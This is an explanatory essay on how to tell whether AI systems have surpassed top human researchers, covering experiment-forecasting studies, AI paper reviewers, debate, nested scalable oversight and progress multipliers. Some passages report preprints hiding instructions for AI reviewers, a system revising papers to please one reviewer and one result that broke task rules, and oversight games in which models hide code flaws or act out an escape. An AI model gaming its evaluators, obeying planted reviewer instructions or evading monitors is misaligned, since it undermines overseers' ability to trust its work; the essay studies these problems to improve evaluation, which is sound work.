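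taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* reports that GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold, and that people also overestimated them. GPT-4's correlations were lower on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of a single study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, and found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

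Pooling predictions helps only if people make different mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed far more often than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.53. The paper estimates that their fifteen opinions were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, because they shared beliefs about what makes a good web page.

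Experts sometimes know the limits of their knowledge better than AI models do. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, AI models got between 14% and 26% of questions right and domain experts got about 20%. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models could not tell in this way which questions they could answer. The experts would get credit for this ability under a Brier score, but not under plain accuracy.

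None of these studies made the comparison the milestone requires, because none had the best AI researchers forecast experiments like the ones they run at work, with time to think and access to past results.

### Forecasting machine learning experiments

More recent tests on AI research have better questions but no human forecasters. Bansal and colleagues took eight old data science competitions and started from a mediocre solution to each. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes, of which 269 gave usable results. To get failures as well as successes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the score worse while still looking like sensible proposals. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

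The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its forecasts and the results shared about half their variation. Fable 5.1 had 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, and the two models with public weights less than 0.2. Opus 5.5 got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.94 on a task about toxic comments but only 0.39 on one about recognising dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights, expecting it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also forecast a large drop, but the score rose by about the size of a typical change on that task.

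The test was probably easier than real research because it mixed promising ideas with ones meant to fail, while a laboratory has to choose among ideas that all look promising.

All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast about 1.2. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate large effects. If she can't tell which of ten promising ideas will turn out to be spectacular, she should forecast a moderate gain for each, and she will be too low for the one that is. With an R² of 0.49, she would forecast only about 1 when the real change was 2. The published figures imply that Opus 5.5's forecasts were slightly too bold, since the average result was about 0.8 when it forecast a gain of 1.

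Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 results from larger experiments in nine research settings, including training small language models and making a model respond faster. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours on H100 chips. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of changes it hadn't seen. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings averaged 0.51 (1 would be a perfect ranking) over five of the settings. It rose to 0.77 when Opus 5 could read the records of earlier experiments from the same setting.

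Access to the records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with records (0.64) beat the best without them (0.62). Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level added only 0.04. A fair comparison therefore has to give people and AI systems the same records. Otherwise a company could test a system that has read thousands of internal results against outside experts who have read none, and mistake the difference in information for a difference in research taste.

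### The noise floor

No forecaster can get every result exactly right, because running the same experiment twice gives slightly different results. The noise floor is the error that even a perfect forecaster would make.

In a side test to TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed during the contest, using the earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run, so an error of 1 means the forecast missed by the size of a typical change. Predicting that the score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.608, and predicting that it would match the best so far gave 0.561.

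Rerunning 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new random seeds gave an estimate of the lowest achievable error, or floor. Even someone who knew the true average for each experiment would have an error of 0.211. The real floor is probably higher, because the reruns repeated the training and scoring but not the writing of the code, which can also vary. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and the estimated floor. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Nobody asked the human experts to forecast these experiments, so their error is unknown.

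Random variation between runs can hide large differences in forecasting ability. Suppose repeated runs of an experiment vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. A good researcher's forecasts miss the true average by 0.5 points, and a superhuman system's miss it by 0.1. The forecast error and the random variation combine as squares, so the researcher's typical measured error is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and the system's is √(1 + 0.01), or 1.00. The system's forecasts are five times closer to the true average, but its measured error is only about 10% lower. If the organisers run each experiment nine times and use the average result, the standard deviation of the result falls to a third of a point and the measured errors become 0.60 and 0.35. This makes the difference easy to see, but running the experiments costs nine times as much.

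Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of the variation that Opus 5.5 couldn't explain may have been noise that nobody could have predicted.

### What a good forecast is worth

Bansal and colleagues also show how to turn R² into a measure of research value. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas but can only test one. The gains from the ideas follow a normal curve, and the best of the 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the average idea. A model ranks the ideas, and its forecasts have a correlation of r with the real gains. Its favourite has a forecast about 2.5 standard deviations above the average forecast. Because the forecasts are imperfect, the expected gain is only r times that, or 2.5r. Then

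(expected gain of the top-ranked idea) / (expected gain of the best idea) = 2.5r / 2.5 = r = √R²

The 2.5 cancels, so the ratio would be the same for any number of ideas. An R² of 0.49 gives a ratio of 0.70, so Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain of the best idea, compared with 62% for Astra's. With 100 ideas, a laboratory that tested only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would gain 1.75 standard deviations, about as much as if it tested 16 ideas at random and kept the best.

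The effects of real ideas don't follow a normal curve so closely. Most of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' data had little effect, and the models were worse at recognising the few large ones than at predicting whether a change would help. But Wang and colleagues tested selection directly by letting a model choose three experiments out of sixteen. In the setting with the smallest language model, choosing at random produced an average gain 0.0132 lower than picking the best candidate. With Opus 5 choosing, the shortfall was 0.0028 without past records and 0.0007 with them. In a longer simulation of eight rounds, having records from the start increased the best gain found by 15.8%.

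### Forecasting one's own proposals

The forecasters in these studies mostly judged ideas they had not proposed themselves. Researchers also have to judge their own ideas, and Kanke tested how well AI models do this. He gave six models seven recent papers on language models and asked them to propose five small experiments for each paper, working either alone or as a team of copies. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for success, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked the experiment against its other four. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked.

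The agents' average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the success rate on the other papers as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did almost as well, with a difference of 0.006 and an interval that included zero. The agents had also searched the literature and looked at the code, but this didn't measurably improve their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a score of 0.179.

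Agents that choose their own questions are hard to compare. Astra set strict thresholds, and its proposals met them 20% of the time, while Fable 5.1's met theirs 55% of the time. Astra had a Brier score of 0.120 and Fable 5.1 had 0.222, where lower is better, but part of that gap comes from the difference in success rates. Always predicting 20% for Astra's experiments would have scored 0.160, and always predicting 55% for Fable 5.1's would have scored 0.248. Astra improved on this baseline by 25% and Fable 5.1 by 10%. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis and all four results supported it, but one counted as a failure because its author had set the threshold at 8 percentage points rather than 5.

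The agents were worse at choosing which experiments to run. Three AI auditors picked the most valuable experiment from each set of five, and the agent's first choice matched theirs 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written first matched the auditors' choice about as often. Agents tended to write the obvious follow-ups first and then rank them highest. All the judges were AI models, and Kanke notes that the study has no human baseline.

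### From good forecaster to good researcher

A system can be excellent at forecasting results in a field and still be a poor researcher in it. GPT-4 matched pooled human forecasts in social science, but nobody would call it a superhuman social scientist, and its compute multiplier on TasteVal was 0.03. It forecast survey results by imitating the respondents, which has little to do with thinking of a good experiment.

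Forecasting AI experiments may be closer to research, because nobody can do it by imitating survey respondents. Bansal and colleagues' test and TasteVal's main contest both ranked Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Astra in that order. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Wen and colleagues' experts predicted results no better than chance, though many had published research on the same topics. Perhaps nine minutes was too short for them to use what they knew, or perhaps researchers succeed mainly by trying things, noticing what went wrong and trying again, without much need to predict the result. If the second explanation is right, beating people at forecasting is a weak test, and showing that a system has passed the best human researcher takes other evidence.

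A forecasting test may also favour unimportant experiments. People have little reason to run an experiment if they already know its result, and a test made up of such experiments would give everyone a good score. In rTaste, the proposals that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious reached their thresholds less often than the rest, so an agent could look like a better forecaster by avoiding them. It would be better to select experiments on which the system disagrees with human experts, whether or not the experts agree with one another. Using only experiments on which the experts disagree with one another would also pick out cases where better judgement could help, but it would exclude many cases in which a superhuman system could outpredict them, since experts can agree and be wrong, as the A/B testers were.

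This also reduces the compute needed for the test. If the researcher and the system both give an outcome a probability of 0.6, they will get the same score whatever happens, so running the experiment can't show which of them predicts better. The organisers can record a tie and use their compute for experiments where the predictions differ, such as 0.3 and 0.8.

Cost matters because the tests need to be large. A test would need about 1,500 pairs of ideas to reliably distinguish a forecaster who picks the better idea 65% of the time from one who picks it 60% of the time, if the two make independent mistakes. Experts had spent 103 hours on each idea in the unpublished projects that Wen and colleagues used. AI agents can now write the code much more cheaply, but the experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection still took an average of 65 hours on an H100, and those that used trial and error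 to train a model to write code took about 400. A company's largest training runs may produce only a few results a year, so a forecasting contest, like TasteVal, would have to rely mostly on small experiments.

Whoever picks the questions can bias the result. A company could choose experiments similar to ones it has run privately, or change the wording until its system did well. Drawing the sample at random from a queue helps, but the company still decides what goes into the queue. In a stricter design, two rival AI companies and a group of independent researchers could each contribute a third of the experiments, and each side would be scored only on the questions it hadn't written. Rivals have reason to look for experiments that the system will get wrong, so a win would be stronger evidence of the system's ability.

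None of these remedies tests whether a forecaster can come up with good ideas. Suppose a system forecasts perfectly but has only ordinary ideas, while a researcher's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the results but the gains from her ideas have twice the standard deviation. Each picks one idea out of 100 of their own. On average, the system gains 2.5 of its standard deviations. The researcher's best idea would gain 5, but with her less accurate forecasts she can expect half of that, the same as the system. In this model, then, doubling the spread of one's ideas helps as much as doubling the accuracy of one's forecasts. Better forecasts could improve Opus 5.5's choices by at most 43%, since its correlation is 0.70 and 1/0.70 is 1.43, while the model sets no limit on how good new ideas can be.

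Kanke proposes a test that would measure forecasting and idea generation together. An agent would get a fixed research budget, spend it on whichever of its own proposals it thought most promising, and revise its plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. Bad forecasts would waste money, but a good forecaster with dull ideas would have nothing worth funding.

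## Comparing AI systems with each other and using AI to help human judges

Kanke's proposal requires finding strong researchers to compete with every new model, which is slow and expensive. If models keep improving, human results will also fall so far behind that we would learn little about the newest model from seeing it beat them. Chess programmers faced both problems, so they let engines play each other and rated them on the same kind of scale that human players use.

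### Rating systems that never met a human

The scale takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. If A is 400 points ahead, the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is the same as odds of ten to one. These odds multiply along a chain. Suppose one engine is 400 points above the best human, and a newer engine is 400 points above the first. The newer engine's odds against the human are 10 × 10, or a hundred to one, and its expected score is 100/101, or about 99%, although the two have never played.

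The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates engines from thousands of games on standard hardware, and in 2000 it used games between engines and people to calibrate its ratings. Most other lists aren't calibrated against people, so only the differences between engines mean much. In November 2026, one of these lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, rated the engine Stockfish at about 3650. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings are on different scales, but Stockfish would be far stronger even if its rating were much too high. Carlsen could expect to score about 1.2% against it if the ratings were directly comparable, and only about 6% if Stockfish's were 300 points too high.

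Small differences take far more games to establish. An engine rated seven Elo points above its rival is expected to score 51% against it. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point takes nearly 10,000 games, or somewhat fewer if many are drawn.

### Why the chain is weaker for research

Research often has no rule that decides who won, so an Elo rating can depend on the judge's opinion. Google Research's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, gives its ideas Elo ratings using its own automated evaluation. Seven experts supplied 15 open research goals along with their best guesses at solutions. The longer the system worked, the higher it rated its own results, until they passed those of unassisted experts. Google Research states that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. It compared them with accuracy on a set of hard science questions, but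 that check covers only questions with known answers.

The arithmetic also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Suppose three AI systems compete on training data, model design and speed. A ranks first, second and third on these, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who knew only the first two results would multiply the two sets of 2-to-1 odds and expect A to beat C 80% of the time, but A wins only one time in three. Research draws on many skills that don't always go together, so an evaluator should test some of the distant pairs directly.

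TasteVal avoids the first problem by using measured scores, and its chain of reference models connects the newest models to human experts. But an error in the comparison with the experts carries through to every later model. That comparison can also go out of date, because the experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments, and fewer researchers are likely to work without it each year. Their scores will still help show whether AI has passed an unaided human, but a laboratory deciding whether it still needs its researchers would want to know how well they do with AI tools.

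### What ScientistTwo's results show

When measurements don't show which research is better, a developer can ask another AI system to judge. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistTwo* for a system they built at Google. The system takes the problem and code from a published machine learning paper and tries to improve on its method. Its agents list the method's weaknesses, propose ideas, and test them on part of the benchmark before running the promising ones in full. They then remove components one at a time to see which ones matter, write a paper, and revise it to satisfy an AI reviewer, running extra experiments if necessary. Across the 33 problems in their cost analysis, a paper took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

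ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems, each of which came with datasets and metrics for measuring performance. But the human authors had to choose the problem and invent a method, while ScientistTwo started from their finished work. Authors also have little reason to keep improving a method once it is good enough to publish. So the result shows that the system can usually improve on a recent paper, which is a much smaller achievement than producing the original.

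The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Both figures leave out the 21 failures. Counting those as zero would lower the average to about 20%. Percentage gains also depend on how the metric is expressed. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is a gain of about 1%, but the same improvement is a 50% gain if expressed as cutting the error rate from 2% to 1%. ScientistTwo also picked its best idea using the same full-benchmark results that went into the paper, so part of each gain may be luck.

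Nam and colleagues then had two AI reviewers rate the papers from 1 to 10. The agents had revised their papers to satisfy one of these reviewers, ScholarPeer, while the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had played no part in development. The table gives average ratings and, in brackets, the share of papers each reviewer would accept.

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
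| Human papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 (66%) | 5.5 (76%) |
| ScientistTwo on the same problems | 7.3 (88%) | 5.6 (76%) |
| Human "spotlight" papers at ICML 2026 | 6.9 (80%) | 6.1 (97%) |
| ScientistTwo on the same problems | 7.6 (94%) | 5.7 (69%) |

ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers above spotlights, the papers that a conference singles out as especially good, but the Stanford reviewer rated them clearly below spotlights. The Stanford reviewer put ScientistTwo's papers 0.1 points above the ordinary NeurIPS papers, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.17. The comparison also slightly favours ScientistTwo, because its scores cover only the problems on which it succeeded, while the human scores cover all of the problems.

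The 49 papers on ICML problems show the effect of revising for one reviewer. ScholarPeer accepted 23 of the first drafts and the Stanford reviewer accepted 24. After one round of revision and extra experiments, they accepted 39 and 36. After a second round, ScholarPeer accepted 46 but the Stanford reviewer accepted only 34. The first round seems to have made the papers better, or at least more attractive to both reviewers, while the second seems to have made them more attractive only to ScholarPeer. *AppliedScientist* (2026), on a similar loop of review and revision, argues that a stronger AI scientist doesn't help if its reviewer consistently rewards the wrong changes.

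Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good and higher scores favor ScientistTwo. The average was 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of benchmarks and comparisons, and 2.9 for the methods. This result is close to the Stanford reviewer's, and Nam and colleagues concede that the system does not yet consistently reach spotlight quality.

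Reviewers who only read the text would have missed some faults. Before Nam and colleagues added agents to catch such problems, 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match their code, and one got its result by breaking the rules of the task. In the 936-agent study, re-running the code exposed errors that text-only AI review had missed. Nam and colleagues have put all 86 papers online, so outsiders can look for remaining faults. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most of the evidence comes from the system's developers, and it found no public release of the system itself.

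### How AI judges go wrong

Developers usually validate an AI reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 66% for the reviewer that grades papers written by The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The 66% was measured on papers published after the model's training data ended, and it is comparable to the agreement between human reviewers. As on TASTE, a reviewer with better judgement than the people who set the standard could get a lower score for disagreeing with them.

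Adding more AI reviewers helps little if they share their mistakes, like Goldman's disciples, and agreement alone can't show whether they do. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) had Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 review 75 papers by five automated research systems. Gemini's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.907, which the paper treats as evidence that automated review is reliable. But GPT-5.4's agreement with the other two was only about 0.32. Gemini and Claude may both be right, or they may share a preference that GPT-5.4 lacks. The systems' average scores also ranged from 1.00 to 2.47 out of 5, so the reviewers were mostly separating very bad papers from bad ones, which is probably easier than ranking excellent work.

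AI judges may also favour text like their own. An evaluator can check for this by having each model grade every model's papers. Suppose A gives its own papers 7 and B's papers 6, while B gives its own 7 and A's 6. Either judge's scores alone would put its own papers ahead, but the combined scores are tied and show that each judge favours its own papers. This check can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If every language model prefers machine-written prose to human prose, every AI judge will favour the AI papers, and adding more AI judges will only make the result look more certain.

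Authors can also manipulate a judge on purpose. In 2025 journalists found preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, for instance in white text that a human reader wouldn't see. Hidden text is easy to remove, but it is harder to stop an author, human or AI, from submitting hundreds of drafts to a public AI reviewer and keeping the one that scores best. ScientistTwo's second round of revision shows how this can happen without any intention to cheat.

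### Debate

The methods so far replace the human judge with an AI. Another approach keeps a weaker judge and has stronger systems help it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides which one won.

Debate is designed so that the judge only has to check the last point the debaters disagree about. Suppose a system defends a research conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check one. The opponent claims there is a mistake and has to say which half of the argument contains it. The debaters then argue about whether the result at the halfway point is correct, and repeat the process within the half they disagree about. After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it. A system that knows its argument contains a mistake can expect to lose,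 so it does better by arguing honestly.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result behind debate, which is that with optimal play, a judge who can only do a reasonable amount of checking can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But real debaters may not play optimally. For example, an opponent may suspect an error in a tangled argument without being able to find it. A 2025 version called prover-estimator debate sets out conditions under which the verdicts should still be correct in such cases. The guarantees also assume that the debaters have trained on the judge's verdicts until their strategies stop changing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker judges with debaters that had no such training, so its results are only indirect evidence about debate as the theory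 describes it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the gap in ability between the judge and the other system affects the outcome. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or see through a "Houdini". In one, the Guard judges a three-round debate. In the others, models play the party game Mafia, hide flaws in computer code, or act out an AI's attempt to escape from its company. Engels and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings for each role and compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

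In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, better judges were right more often, and more capable debaters did not mislead them more. But Engels and colleagues estimated that when the system under examination is 400 points above the first trusted judge, debate gives the right verdict only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game, where random play almost never wins. The rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

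These estimates already allow for intermediate judges. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose a checker has a 600-point advantage over a deceiver of equal general ability, because catching errors is easier than hiding them, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both skills. If the final system is 800 points above the first checker in general ability, a checker that judges it directly is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each checker is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so all four checks succeed with probability 0.91⁴, or about 68%.

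The four steps help a lot, but the procedure still fails about one time in three. Engels and colleagues found that one check is better than several if hiding errors is easier than catching them. Whether AI judges can keep up with AI researchers therefore depends on whether checking research is easier than producing it, which John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagreed about.

None of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used for debate involves research. The unpublished experiments from the forecasting tests would make a better trial, because they are research-level and have known results. Two copies of a strong model could argue over which of two methods had won, and a weaker model or a junior researcher would judge. If the judge's accuracy rose from 50% without the debate to 65% with it, that would be direct evidence that debate helps people judge research. The organisers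 would have to hide the results from both the debaters and the judge, because a debater who knew the answer would make the task easier than judging a new experiment.

### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2023 as a small-scale analogy for humans supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the trained model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 and far better than its supervisor.

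A model trained on a person's judgments can become more accurate than that person if the person's mistakes are random. Suppose a junior researcher labels 1,000 pairs of experiments by which one will work better and gets 70% right, with random errors. A model that already knows a lot about machine learning may learn the rule behind the correct labels and ignore the wrong ones. But if the researcher is wrong because he always prefers the more complicated method, the model can learn that preference just as easily.

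The usual measure is how much of the gap between teacher and student the training closes:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the training recovers 20 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, or two thirds of the gap. An evaluator needs the correct answers to calculate this. An evaluator who had them for superhuman research wouldn't need the weaker teacher, so researchers can only measure the method on easier problems and hope that it also works for superhuman research.

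### The first link

If the human anchor in chess were wrong because people had misjudged how strong the engines of 2000 were, every later engine's rating would be off by the same amount. The engines would still be in the right order, because the rules decide each game. When AI systems judge research, the first human check also determines what counts as good work, and people can only do that check on work they can grade themselves.

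Suppose people approve an AI judge that is nearly always right but underrates simple methods. That judge then helps select and train the next one, which picks up the same bias, and so on. The tenth judge may be far more capable than the first and still underrate simple methods, and all ten will agree with each other.

The evaluators could catch this by running the experiments for a random sample of each judge's verdicts. They would have to do this for every new judge, because a judge that is reliable on one generation's work may not be reliable on the next. This is practical when an experiment takes a few days on one chip. For the choice of a research programme, or for an idea that matters only in a company's largest training runs, there may be no result to check the verdict against. A verdict on the strongest system is then no more reliable than the check that people made on the first judge.

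## Inferring research ability from the pace of progress

All the tests so far involve judging or measuring pieces of research one at a time. It might be simpler to look at the result the research is meant to produce. AI companies employ researchers to make AI systems better, so if an AI system does that job far better than people can, AI should begin to improve faster. An observer could notice this without understanding the experiments.

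### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland express the idea as a progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. They imagine two copies of the leading AI company, neither of which may add much computing power. Only the first may use AI to improve its algorithms. If the second needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

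The usual measure of progress in algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train a model to the same level with half the computing power. Gains in efficiency multiply from year to year, so the formula compares logarithms:

progress multiplier = ln(yearly growth with AI) / ln(yearly growth without AI)

Suppose efficiency tripled every year while people worked alone, and grew ninefold in a year once AI systems took part. The multiplier on the pace of progress is ln 9 / ln 3, or 2, because two years at the old pace would also have produced a ninefold gain. Dividing 9 by 3 gives 3, which is too high, because three years at the old pace would have produced a 27-fold gain.

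Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman AI researcher would make progress 25 times as fast. Efficiency that used to triple every year would then grow by about 70% in a week, which would be hard to miss. But their estimate rests mainly on surveys that asked researchers about imaginary scenarios, so the real effect could be much smaller. They guess that a system that is better than any person only at writing code would make progress 5 times as fast, even though they expect it to speed up the coding itself about a hundredfold.

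The result also depends on the old pace, which is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast efficiency was growing. One estimate is 3 times a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Two others, for the whole training process, are 3.5 and 10 times a year. If a company now measured ninefold growth in a year for the whole process, its multiplier would be 1.75 if the old pace was 3.5 times a year and 0.95 if it was 10, so the same year could be a large acceleration or a slight slowdown.

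### Other reasons for a change of pace

A company can make faster progress by buying chips or hiring people, even if its researchers are no better. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned in May 2026 that a recent jump in performance was a single data point, and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that companies couldn't sustain.

Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output times the square root of the compute available for experiments. The pace then doubles if a company quadruples its experimental compute, or if an AI system makes every researcher four times as productive. An observer who sees only the pace can't tell which of these happened.

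Progress can also speed up for a while because AI agents are good at one kind of improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 chip-hours each, and AI can only improve the second. If it makes that step ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 chip-hours to 55. A second tenfold gain in that step only lowers the total to 50.5.

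A shortage of chips has the opposite effect and can hide a much better researcher. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding, and half on waiting for experiments. A system that does the first half ten times as fast makes the project 1.82 times as fast, and a system that does it a hundred times as fast makes the project 1.98 times as fast. An observer would have trouble telling the two systems apart by the project's pace. A shortage of people's time works the same way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code.

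These shortages mask speed more than they mask good ideas, because a system with better ideas needs fewer experiments per success.

### Estimating what people would have done

To correct for these effects, an analyst compares the observed progress with an estimate of the progress human researchers would have made alone with the same compute. The analyst works out how progress depended on chips and staff in years when AI contributed little, then applies that relationship to this year's chips and staff. Suppose efficiency grew threefold a year in those years and ninefold this year, but the company now has more chips, and the old relationship implies that its people alone would have managed 4.5-fold growth. The multiplier is then ln 9 / ln 4.5, or 1.46, instead of the 2 given by ln 9 / ln 3. If they would have managed sixfold growth, it is 1.23.

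This estimate becomes less reliable every year. The old relationship comes from smaller models and smaller clusters, and it may not hold for much larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues also found no published data on how much compute companies use to run AI models for their own research. As fewer people work without AI, there is less current evidence of what people can do without it. By August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

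Companies can ask their staff how much longer the work would take without AI, but the answers vary enormously. In April 2026, Anthropic employees were reporting that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That month, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated with low confidence that AI had sped up their labour only about 1.55 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a twelvefold gain from the newest internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal polls and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

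### What the companies measure

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in the work directly. Its R&D Automation Index rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5, full autonomy, on any of it.

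According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's contribution. Claude is therefore rating its own share of the work. Anthropic could check for bias by having employees rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

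Even if every rating is right, the index gives little information about pace. Suppose each share of the work takes the same share of the time. If Claude did the 26% instantly and changed nothing else, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If it also doubled the speed of the roughly 64% on which it collaborates, the work would take 42% as long, a speed-up of about 2.4 times. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how fast Claude improved, since a small gain in ability can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once.

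OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. In those measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported that month in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A system that often needs help within a single working day is still useful as an intern, but it is a long way from doing the job of the best human researcher.

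The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report reproduced in Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, or at least that OpenAI encourages their use, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's algorithms improve.

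### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside estimate of one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

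The estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

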